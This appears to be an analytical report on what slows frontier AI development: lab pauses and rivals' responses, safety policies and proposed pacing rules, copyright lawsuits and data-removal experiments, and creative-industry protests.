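Staff dissent is a possible cause of only one delay on record, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that affected a release.

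Commercial timing is harder to rule out as a reason for the delay. When Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining, it had a new base model to improve and its main rival had just paused training. RogerDearnaley also suspects that the American labs worried less about Chinese competitors by then, because the labs had made it harder to train cheaper models on their models' outputs. These conditions would have made a delay less commercially damaging, but they would not have made Anthropic want one unless its security was already behind schedule.

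Apart from delays that followed specific incidents, the only training delay was Anthropic's postponement of 42 to 61 days in 2026. Amodei has denied that outside pressure influences such decisions. On the day of the flotation, he promised that neither commercial nor political pressure would decide how fast Anthropic builds AI, according to EconoTimes. He made the same promise to investors and protesters, who wanted opposite things.

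The timing of the public criticism helps to test that denial. In mid-November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and on 19 November more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, as Nolan reports. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. Neither event can have caused the postponement, because Anthropic had disclosed it in October.

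A rumour that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption spread in the last days of November, so it cannot have caused the postponement either, but earlier pressure could have. By July, critics of the staff statement were already complaining that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Postponing a run without waiting for government action is one way to answer that complaint.

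The 14-day wait is more likely to have resulted from the November protests. Amodei announced it eleven days after the march, it covers the practice the marchers wanted to ban, and Nolan presents his longer waiting period as a response to such critics. But Amodei had named the same practice as his main concern in September, so he may have planned the wait before the march. If the protests caused it, they slowed Anthropic's research by perhaps a day or two for each new model.

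## How rivals respond when one lab slows

A delay at one lab delays the frontier only if no rival reaches the same capability in the meantime. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run could delay the frontier by several weeks, a few days or not at all, depending on how far ahead the company is and what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs do while it waits.

### Lead and delay

If the leader, lab A, slips by d while its nearest rival, lab B, keeps to its schedule, the frontier slips by d or by lab A's lead L, whichever is smaller:

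frontier delay = min(d, L)

If lab A has a two-month lead over lab B, a six-week delay at lab A delays the frontier by six weeks, because lab A still gets there first. A four-month delay at lab A delays the frontier by only two months, because lab B gets there first.

A slip by lab B alone doesn't delay the frontier, but it lengthens lab A's lead. If lab B also slips by six weeks, lab A's four-month slip delays the frontier by three and a half months instead of two. Overlapping pauses can therefore delay the frontier more than the same pauses would separately.

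In this formula, d is the delay to capability, which can be much shorter than the delay a lab announces. Eli Lifland (2026) models Anthropic's six-week postponement in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because the lab's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

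Past records give a rough estimate of the lead, L. On Epoch AI's index, the top position passed from one lab to another six times between September 2024 and September 2026. The six records that fell had stood for 16 to 104 days, with a median of about 45. If each of those record models had been released six weeks late while rivals kept to their schedules, the frontier would have slipped by 35 days on average. A four-month delay to each would have raised the average to 53 days. These figures rely on release dates, and they overstate the lead whenever the rival's model was much better than the record it broke.

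The choice of measure can also change the answer completely. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run for 10 to 39 days in summer 2026 and launched GPT-6 Astra soon after restarting it. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. At 15 points a year, that two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress, which is longer than the hold. If the hold delayed Astra, the public frontier on this measure therefore probably slipped by the whole delay.

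*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Astra scored five points below Fable 5.1 on the firm's separate Intelligence Index, so a delay to Astra could not have moved the frontier on that index. Fable 5.1 also led on Lee's software engineering scores, 167 to 164. Anthropic had also finished training a stronger unreleased model in July, which may already have matched Astra.

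### When rivals change their plans

When one lab slows, some rivals may speed up. They can spend more on computing, time a launch to fill the gap, or hire researchers who would rather keep building than wait. Others may slow down because they depend on the leader. Developers that use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, have less to copy when the leader stops improving. The table gives the frontier delay when lab A has a two-month lead.

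| What lab B does | Lab A slips six weeks | Lab A slips four months |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its schedule | 6 weeks | 2 months |
| Arrives one month early | 1 month | 1 month |
| Arrives three months early | Frontier arrives 1 month sooner | Frontier arrives 1 month sooner |
| Loses half as much time as lab A | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Copies lab A's pause | 6 weeks | 4 months |

A release delay leaves imitators with nothing new to distil but does not slow the lab's own research, so its lead over them grows.

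A lab that pauses falls further behind if its competitors are using AI to help build AI. Rodriguez points out that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI systems could do all of its research, they might complete several months' worth in that time.

When progress is accelerating, a lab that pauses can fall further behind in capability without the delay growing longer. Suppose two labs follow the same accelerating path and one freezes for a month when progress runs at one index point a month. A year later, when progress runs at ten points a month, the paused lab is ten points behind but still only one month late. The acceleration leaves the frontier delay unchanged but gives the lab a stronger reason not to pause. Growing chip supplies help the paused lab, because it restarts with more computing power than it had when it stopped.

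Waiting periods can add up to longer delays because they apply to every new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous, and his ranges are wide. If each new model sped up research by 10%, the delay would be only a day or two per model. Lifland's delays are much longer, presumably because AI speeds up research far more in his forecast.

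The evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is mixed. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's claim that its agents do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model that the company rates "high" for its ability to accelerate AI development. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, none met the standard it expects of employees.

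### What rivals released during the holds

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September 2026 and released its next flagship on 17 November. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run was due to start in November. The table lists the main releases in that period, with their November scores on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Date | Lab | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Sep | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 |
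| 30 Sep | Google | Gemini 4 Argon (selected users) | – |
| 9 Nov | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| 10 Nov | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| 12 Nov | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – |
| 16 Nov | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | – |
| 17 Nov | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 |
| 18 Nov | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |

The November dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). September scores are not comparable with November ones, because GPT-6 Astra's score went from 61 on 3 September to 53 by the end of that month and about 57 in November.

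Google gained the most ground. Before Argon, its best model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 12 points below GPT-6 Astra on the September scale. Argon matched Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), and by November Carbon was about three points ahead of it. OpenAI thus briefly lost its place near the top because of its two-month gap between flagships. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Fable 5.2 on the day it came out.

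Google may have brought some launches forward in response to its rivals' pauses, but nobody outside the company knows the dates it originally planned. Argon was its first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months, and Neon was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google announced Argon ten days after OpenAI's pause began, which is too soon to have trained a model in reply. Neon scored only one point more than Carbon, and its main advantage was price.

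During this period, Meta released Muse Ember, which handles repetitive tasks and costs $0.10 per million input tokens, and Baidu and the start-up Thinking Machines also released low-cost models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's list of November flagships includes nothing from Meta or xAI. None of these companies appears to have used OpenAI's pause to take the lead.

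Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index until Fable 5.2 passed it in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index within days. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google claimed first place on Artificial Analysis' coding agent index, though its score of 58.6 was less than a point above two Claude models. With three labs this close, a pause by any one of them would barely delay the public frontier.

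### Chinese labs and open-weight models

If all the American labs paused together, the size of their lead over Chinese developers would limit how long the pause delayed the frontier. Ortutay reports Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei favours export controls on chips partly because they preserve this lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, especially when considering whether Chinese labs would push the frontier far beyond where the Americans had stopped.

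Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, though some flagships, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, are closed. Xiaomi said that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). At the time, GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the last Google model above the Flash class before Argon, scored 30. Xiaomi's model was well ahead of where Google had been about seven months earlier, so open-weight models were probably less than seven months behind at least one frontier lab.

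The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that an American slowdown would also slow China. Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If a share c of any American delay passes to China, the formula becomes

frontier delay = min(d, L + c × d)

If Chinese labs' progress slowed by one third when American labs paused, American labs with a nine-month lead could pause for up to thirteen and a half months before a Chinese lab overtook them. Nobody has a good estimate of how much Chinese progress would slow. Measures that make distillation harder probably reduce that slowdown, though they also lengthen the American lead.

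### Safety policies that depend on competitors

The labs' own rules reflect the fear of falling behind rivals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, once included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

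Pausing only with a significant lead makes some sense for one lab, since a lab without a lead cannot delay the frontier by stopping alone. But if every lab adopts this condition, none will stop when they are close together, even though stopping together would delay the frontier by the full length of the pause. The condition would also rarely be met. If a significant lead meant at least three months, only one of the six leads on Epoch AI's index would have qualified.

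A rule OpenAI adopted in 2025 lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's risky release. The company said at the time that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions limit how far it can lower its standards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, so one careless release could shorten the safety work at a more careful company.

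According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic earlier pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, which it called "a pledge that never has to be kept". Competition clauses allow a lab to carry on but do not oblige it to, and Anthropic has recently gone further than they require. It disclosed its pretraining delay in October without making it conditional on any other lab.

### Common limits proposed by OpenAI

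On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, said the company's September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared standards so that developers can be cautious without falling behind.

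Jakub Pachocki had described how this might work in an essay OpenAI published eight days earlier. Labs would agree on a level of capability, measured partly by log-perplexity, and promise not to go beyond it until they could monitor AI behaviour better. He suggests defining that improvement concretely, for example as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Once labs had achieved it, they would agree on the next limit. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and he doubts that safety research will keep up.

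Under such a limit, the leading lab would have to stop first and wait while its rivals caught up. The limit would not affect the other labs until they reached the same point. A leader would accept this only if it feared the next models more than it valued its lead, or if it expected to lose that lead soon anyway.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The proposal also gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants public agencies or licensed third parties to be able to block training. A lab that suspected its rivals of cheating would have little reason to stop at the limit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that pacing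 across the frontier had to be "predictable" and "verifiable" and could not depend on ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### Plans for national and international pacing

The AI Futures Project proposes rules that would bind all American labs at once, in four forms:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, which leaves none for training.
- **Compute shares.** Each company would spend at least 70% of its computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capability work. It would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with some exceptions, so that any capability work hidden there would help its competitors too.
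- **Older models for AI research.** Labs could use AI in their research only if it had finished training some time before, perhaps nine months.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum.

The designers acknowledge that a national slowdown could achieve little. In their example, full-speed development carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people. The fourth rule would reduce this only to about 40% if the United States also had to stay ahead of China. They stress that these numbers are highly uncertain and serve only to illustrate the method.

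They therefore want international limits as early as possible. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

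Others doubt that governments would carry out such plans. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that no one has ever used the existing American laws to slow a technology. Writing a new rule under them usually takes 12 to 24 months, so a rule proposed today could arrive after the AI advances its supporters most want to slow. Even then, a single judge could suspend it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, conceded to Lawfare that its scenario for an international agreement assumes the government does what the project recommends.

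The money already committed is another obstacle to pausing. *Who Can Say No?* argues that investors have priced in rapid progress, and that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. OpenAI quickly returned to second place after its autumn pause, which suggests that a pause of a few weeks would not set a company back by years. A company that has bought chips can also pause training and use them to serve paying customers instead. The AI Futures Project's compute shares rely on companies being able to do this. Investors who expected ever better models would still lose, however.

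*Who Can Say No?*, a paper by four researchers led by Rikard Rosenbacke, proposes that labs start with a step each can take alone. Each lab would publish who has the power to stop a training run or release, who outside the company checks that decision, and how long it takes to build a model compared with how long it takes to check it. Contracts and laws would come later. The paper examines fifty older safeguards, such as referees and inspections of missile sites, and finds that almost all began with one party adopting a single rule without waiting for the rest.

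Publishing this information takes a lab little effort and reveals nothing about its models' capabilities. The researchers do not ask anyone to slow down, so their proposal would not directly delay frontier development. But it would give each lab some of the information that OpenAI says it lacks about its rivals. If several labs reported that checking took longer than building, each would know that the others had the same reason to wait.

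## Copyright lawsuits and access to training data

A court ruling on copyright could restrict every lab in a country at once, whereas a pause by one lab gives its rivals time. Writers, publishers and musicians have brought dozens of suits over works that labs copied for training. A suit can slow capability work by taking money that would have bought chips, cutting off data, or occupying people who would otherwise build models. By late 2026 the suits had cost a great deal of money, but no frontier lab had announced that it was withdrawing, retraining or delaying a model because of one.

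### The cases so far

Most of the American suits depend on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, including whether the copier has a new purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

| Case | Outcome by late 2026 | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | $1.5 billion settlement, with final approval in July 2026 | None |
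| Kadrey v. Meta | Meta won on fair use in June 2025 | None |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | No ruling yet on fair use | None |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | OpenAI lost in a Munich court in November 2025 | No withdrawal announced |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | Getty lost most of its case in London in November 2025 | None |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | Ross lost on fair use in February 2025 | Ross had already closed |

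The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so Anthropic could have owed up to about $72 billion for the 482,000 books in the case.

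Anthropic settled with authors in September 2025 for about $3,000 a book. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that authors began to receive the money in November 2026, starting with about 70% of each payment. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and gained no licence for future training. It did not have to change any model, and it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 four days after the settlement received preliminary approval.

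In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge denied the authors' motion on fair use and granted Meta's (*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, 2026). He did so largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought authors could often win by showing that large numbers of machine-written books would crowd out their own, an argument known as market dilution. Judge Alsup had rejected the same argument two days earlier.

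That disagreement matters for the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works and that several briefs supporting OpenAI attack the market dilution argument. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide issues without a trial. The US government filed a brief backing OpenAI in September. The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case* notes that such a brief has no legal weight, though it could help the company.

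European judges have disagreed about whether a trained model is itself a copy. In a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and that holding them in the weights counted as copying. A week earlier, a London judge had decided that Stability AI's image generator did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. A company can deal with infringing output by adding a filter, but if the model itself is a copy, the company may have to alter or delete it.

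Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, is the clearest example of a copyright suit stopping an AI company. It shut down in January 2021, four years before the court ruled, and said that the cost of fighting Thomson Reuters's lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. Frontier labs can raise far more than Ross could.

The Times case has also taken up senior executives' time. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a deposition, and lawyers have searched the messages of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed.

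Employees' work on a copyright suit probably delays training very little. If 100 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees each spent two weeks a year on the suit, the company would lose about four years of one person's work, or 0.1% of its annual total. The loss would matter more if it fell on the few people who plan training runs, but lawyers mostly want documents and testimony from executives, product managers and the people who collected the data.

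### What the settlement cost Anthropic

When Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, its annualised revenue had recently passed $5 billion, so the payment equalled about 110 days of revenue. In May 2026 its annualised revenue was over $47 billion, and the same sum equalled about 12 days.

The $1.5 billion settlement is large compared with the cost of a single training run but small compared with Anthropic's compute commitments. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $50 million a run, the settlement would have paid for 30 runs. Labs spend far more on experiments than on final runs, however. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and the settlement would have been 30% of that budget. It is about 0.3% of the value of the compute agreements that Anthropic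 had reportedly signed by August 2026.

A rough upper limit on the delay comes from assuming that the whole payment reduced one year's research computing. Effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, so

delay in years = ln(B ÷ (B − P)) ÷ ln 15

where B is the annual budget for research computing and P is the payment. With a budget of $5 billion, the delay is about 48 days. With a budget of $20 billion, a plausible figure for a large lab in 2026, it is about 10 days.

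However, Anthropic did not have to cut its computing to pay the settlement. It had announced $13 billion of new funding three days before the settlement became public, and it has paid the authors in stages. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised about $93.5 billion, according to Infobae, including the extra shares that banks bought after the initial $81 billion. The settlement was 1.6% of that total. The delay was probably a few days at most, and there may have been none.

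A loss in the Times case could cost much more. Damages for 10.8 million works would total about $32 billion at $3,000 a work, or about $8 billion at $750, the usual legal minimum. These totals are probably too high, because the law allows only one award for a compilation, and a court might treat a whole issue of a newspaper as one work.

### Experiments on removing data

Losing access to data could slow a lab more than losing money, if the data improves its models and nothing can replace it. Researchers have tested this by training similar models with and without the disputed text.

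The largest of these experiments came from Norway, where the government wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters, the individual weights whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. One dataset, of 40 billion words, left out books and newspapers that publishers control. A second, of 82 billion words, included them. The main models all trained on the same number of tokens, so training on the smaller dataset repeated each text more often.

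On 28 Norwegian tasks, the model trained from scratch with the publishers' text scored 6.73% higher on average than the one trained without it. Further training on newspapers improved the weaker model's scores by 6.37% and on nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered them by 1.40%. Part of these gains may come from the 16% increase in training steps rather than from the kind of text.

The publishers' text made very little difference when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Teaching the models to follow instructions also narrowed the gap. Both results suggest that the text matters less to a lab that already has a lot of data and a long post-training stage. But de la Rosa and colleagues note that Mistral may already have learned from similar copyrighted books, since its makers do not disclose their training data.

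The Norwegian project is also a rare case in which rights holders caused researchers to withhold and retrain models. The team had planned to release the models trained without publisher-controlled text. After seeing the results, some rights holders disputed the agreements covering part of the remaining newspapers. The team removed about a billion words and trained replacements, which performed as well as the originals.

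Website owners can also refuse access without suing, by adding instructions for crawlers to a file called robots.txt. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large web dataset and removed every page whose owner had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, which cut the dataset by 8%. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% on ten general tests, compared with 42.8% for the model trained without the blocked pages. A model trained after removing another 4% of the data, from 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

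The researchers found larger losses in specialised knowledge. Restoring blocked medical pages late in a training run of 1.7 trillion tokens raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%. The blocked pages also helped models read facts from tables and lists and reject false claims. News mattered less than the researchers expected, partly because other sites republish it. Even the reduced dataset contained passages from New York Times articles.

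Opt-outs also have less effect on labs that keep old copies. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, follows the instructions a site has in place when it visits, so it still holds pages from sites that have since blocked it. A lab with such an archive loses access only to newer articles.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, went much further and used only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. They gathered 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government records, software and old books, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power. Public-domain and openly licensed text can therefore produce a competent model, but the Llama models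 date from 2023 and were well behind the frontier even then.

### Why the results may not carry over to frontier models

Small models memorise little, so removing text from their training data affects them less. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they asked their models multiple-choice questions drawn from New York Times articles, the model trained on all the data got 28.9% right and the one trained without the blocked pages got 27.5%, while guessing among the four choices would give 25%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, got 89.8%. Because both of their models scored close to chance, the experiment cannot show how much the articles are worth to a model that can absorb them.

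Evidence from commercial models also suggests that size matters. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) studied Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books that developers used for training. The study took 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, removed the name of a character or place from up to 100 passages in each, and asked commercial models to supply the missing names.

Questions about books in Books3 might be easier for models to answer for other reasons, such as the books' fame. The economists therefore used the uneven spread of publication years in Books3, which resulted from when a pirate site was active. A book from 2018 was much more likely to be included than one from 2022. If, after accounting for popularity, publication year affects the answers only through Books3, the differences between years show the effect of access to the full text.

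On this estimate, inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 23% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, relative to their average scores. The gain was between 7% and 9% for the large Llama model, Claude and Gemini, and close to zero for the smallest model, Llama 8B. The absolute gains were small. GPT-3.5, for example, improved by 2.8 percentage points from a base of about 12%. Gains were larger for less popular books, presumably because the models could not learn about them from reviews and summaries.

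In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Matthew Sag objects that the test measures memory rather than ability, because recalling a missing name is almost no evidence of how well a model reasons, summarises or follows instructions. He is right that the 23% does not show a loss of capability. The result is still a reason to be cautious about experiments on small models, because the same books left a trace in the large models and none in the smallest.

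Long texts may also teach something that web pages do not. *Stacked from One* (2026) compared versions of a model trained with and without Books3, which its hosts had taken offline after copyright complaints. The versions trained without it were worse at predicting text. The researchers think the books helped because they were written by skilled authors and contained little noise. That experiment also used a small model.

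*Anchored Decoding* describes a newer model trained on the Common Pile, but it has only 1.8 billion parameters. Apertus, which Swiss universities released in September 2025, has 70 billion. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens after removing sites that had opted out, which shows that a developer can respect opt-outs at a considerable scale. But they did not train a matching model that included the removed pages, so the project does not measure how much those pages would have improved the model.

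Without an experiment at frontier scale, scaling laws give a rough guide. DeepMind researchers fitted this one in 2022:

prediction error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Prediction error is the same kind of quantity as log-perplexity. In the table, N is fixed, the starting point is 15 trillion tokens, and all tokens count as equally useful.

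| Data left | Tokens | Rise in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All except the 8% that opted out | 13.8 trillion | 0.002 |
| Half | 7.5 trillion | 0.018 |
| Only the Common Pile | about 1.9 trillion | 0.066 |

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, measured on code rather than web text, fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This loose comparison suggests that current opt-outs have almost no effect on model performance, while a lab limited to openly licensed text could lose most of a model generation's improvement. Even if the blocked pages were three times as useful as average ones, losing them would raise the error by only about 0.007. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, which needs little copyrighted prose.

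### Licences, scanned books and synthetic text

A lab that loses free access to text can often pay for it. Jia and Nagaraj cite reports that Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, that Wiley received $23 million for one-time access to academic papers, and that Taylor & Francis received about $10 million for the contents of some 3,000 journals. A hundred agreements at Reddit's price would cost $6 billion a year, or 13% of Anthropic's revenue run rate in May 2026. The company could afford that, though it would be a significant expense.

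Money alone would not be enough to license the whole web. *The German Commons* (2025) explains that the origin of web pages is hard to establish and that nobody could get consent from so many authors. The paper's collection of openly licensed German text holds 154 billion tokens, about 1% of what Meta used for Llama 3. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of a training dataset, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

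Licences also affect the fair use argument. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes David Buttle, who runs a licensing coalition for publishers and says that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and others have all signed licensing deals. In his view the deals prove that the content has a market price, and harm to a market is one of the four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use. Each licence therefore protects a lab's supply of text but makes it a little harder for the lab to defend taking other text without paying.

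Books are easier to replace because of Alsup's ruling. Los Andes' *Acuerdo histórico* reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying millions of printed books, cutting off their spines and scanning them. The judge considered this lawful because Anthropic had bought the copies. If the company paid $50 million for five million books, each cost about $10, compared with $3,000 for each pirated book in the settlement. Buying and scanning take months, but a lab can do both while it trains other models.

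Synthetic text, which AI models write, is another substitute. Microsoft has trained small but capable models largely on it. Using synthetic text does not fully avoid the legal question, because the model that wrote it may have learned from copyrighted works. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out of the Common Pile for that reason. Synthetic text also tends to repeat what models already know. Los Andes reports that Anthropic bought books partly to avoid low-quality machine-written text.

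A lab can also reduce its legal risk without removing training data. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method that keeps the output of a model trained on mixed data close to what a second model, trained only on licensed text, would produce. This makes long verbatim copying unlikely. The method would help with complaints about a chatbot's output, but not with the Munich court's view that the model itself is a copy.

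These substitutes are much easier for rich companies than for universities and small developers. Copyright complaints led to the removal of Books3 and of copies of the Pile, a larger open dataset that included it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) notes that a Finnish news agency's archive ended its licence for full-text use in February 2025. Frontier labs had often already collected the same material and do not need to share it. The disputes may therefore have increased the labs' lead over open research, although they did little to slow frontier development.

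### Rulings that could delay the frontier

A higher court could still make copyright a serious constraint by deciding that training on copied text is not fair use and ordering labs to stop using models trained on it. In its original complaint, the Times asked the court to order the destruction of models and datasets that include its articles. To comply, OpenAI would have to filter its data, repeat pretraining and redo months of post-training. If every American lab had to do this and it took six months, the frontier would be delayed by about six months, provided Chinese developers are at least that far behind.

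Labs would have time to prepare for such a ruling. The Times case is almost three years old without a decision on fair use, and appeals could take years more. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the Times sued, is now several generations out of date. As soon as a case turned against it, a lab could leave the disputed text out of the next training run it would have started anyway. The delay would then be closer to the few weeks needed to filter the data, though the new model would also lose whatever capability the disputed text had provided.

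American judges are also unlikely to order a lab to destroy its models, because a plaintiff usually has to show that money would not repair the harm. Licences weaken a lab's claim to fair use, but they help it oppose such an order by showing what the content costs. A judge who ruled for the Times could set damages and leave the two sides to negotiate a royalty.

The Munich ruling would matter more if higher European courts adopted it, because a lab cannot easily remove nine songs from a trained model. But the lab could filter the lyrics, license them or withdraw the product from Germany, and still train in the United States. Only an American ruling that barred labs from using most unlicensed text, without letting them pay for it, would cause a loss on the scale of the last row of the scaling-law table.

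## Protest by writers, actors and artists

Writers, actors and artists have won several concessions through strikes, contracts and publicity, almost all of them about what an AI product may show or how a film studio may use it. In October 2025, OpenAI changed the rules of its video app Sora three days after launching it because Hollywood had objected, whereas copyright suits take years to reach a ruling.

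Organised creators can stop working, refuse the use of their face or voice, and refuse to license their existing work. They can also withdraw their goodwill, which matters to a company that hopes to sell AI tools to studios. A strike stops a television series quickly because the studio constantly needs new scripts. It has little effect on a lab training a language model, since the lab may already hold the writers' earlier scripts, and experiments on removing data suggest that a general model performs almost as well without a modest share of its training text.

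Whoever controls the rights to a face or a cartoon character can limit what customers generate, regardless of what the model has learned. These limits affect video products the most, because many users want to see famous people and characters, and studios are likely buyers.

### The 2023 Hollywood strikes

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, went on strike from 2 May to 27 September 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from 14 July to 9 November. Both strikes were mainly over pay in the streaming era, but AI became one of the most prominent issues. Few studios were using AI to write scripts at the time. As *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* observes, unions and professional bodies often contest AI before it has harmed their members.

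Under the writers' contract, text from an AI system does not count as a writer's work, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also cannot make writers use AI, and they must tell writers if material they give them came from an AI system. The actors' contract requires studios to get an actor's consent, and to pay, before they create or use a digital replica. To use a wholly synthetic performer in a human role, a studio must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

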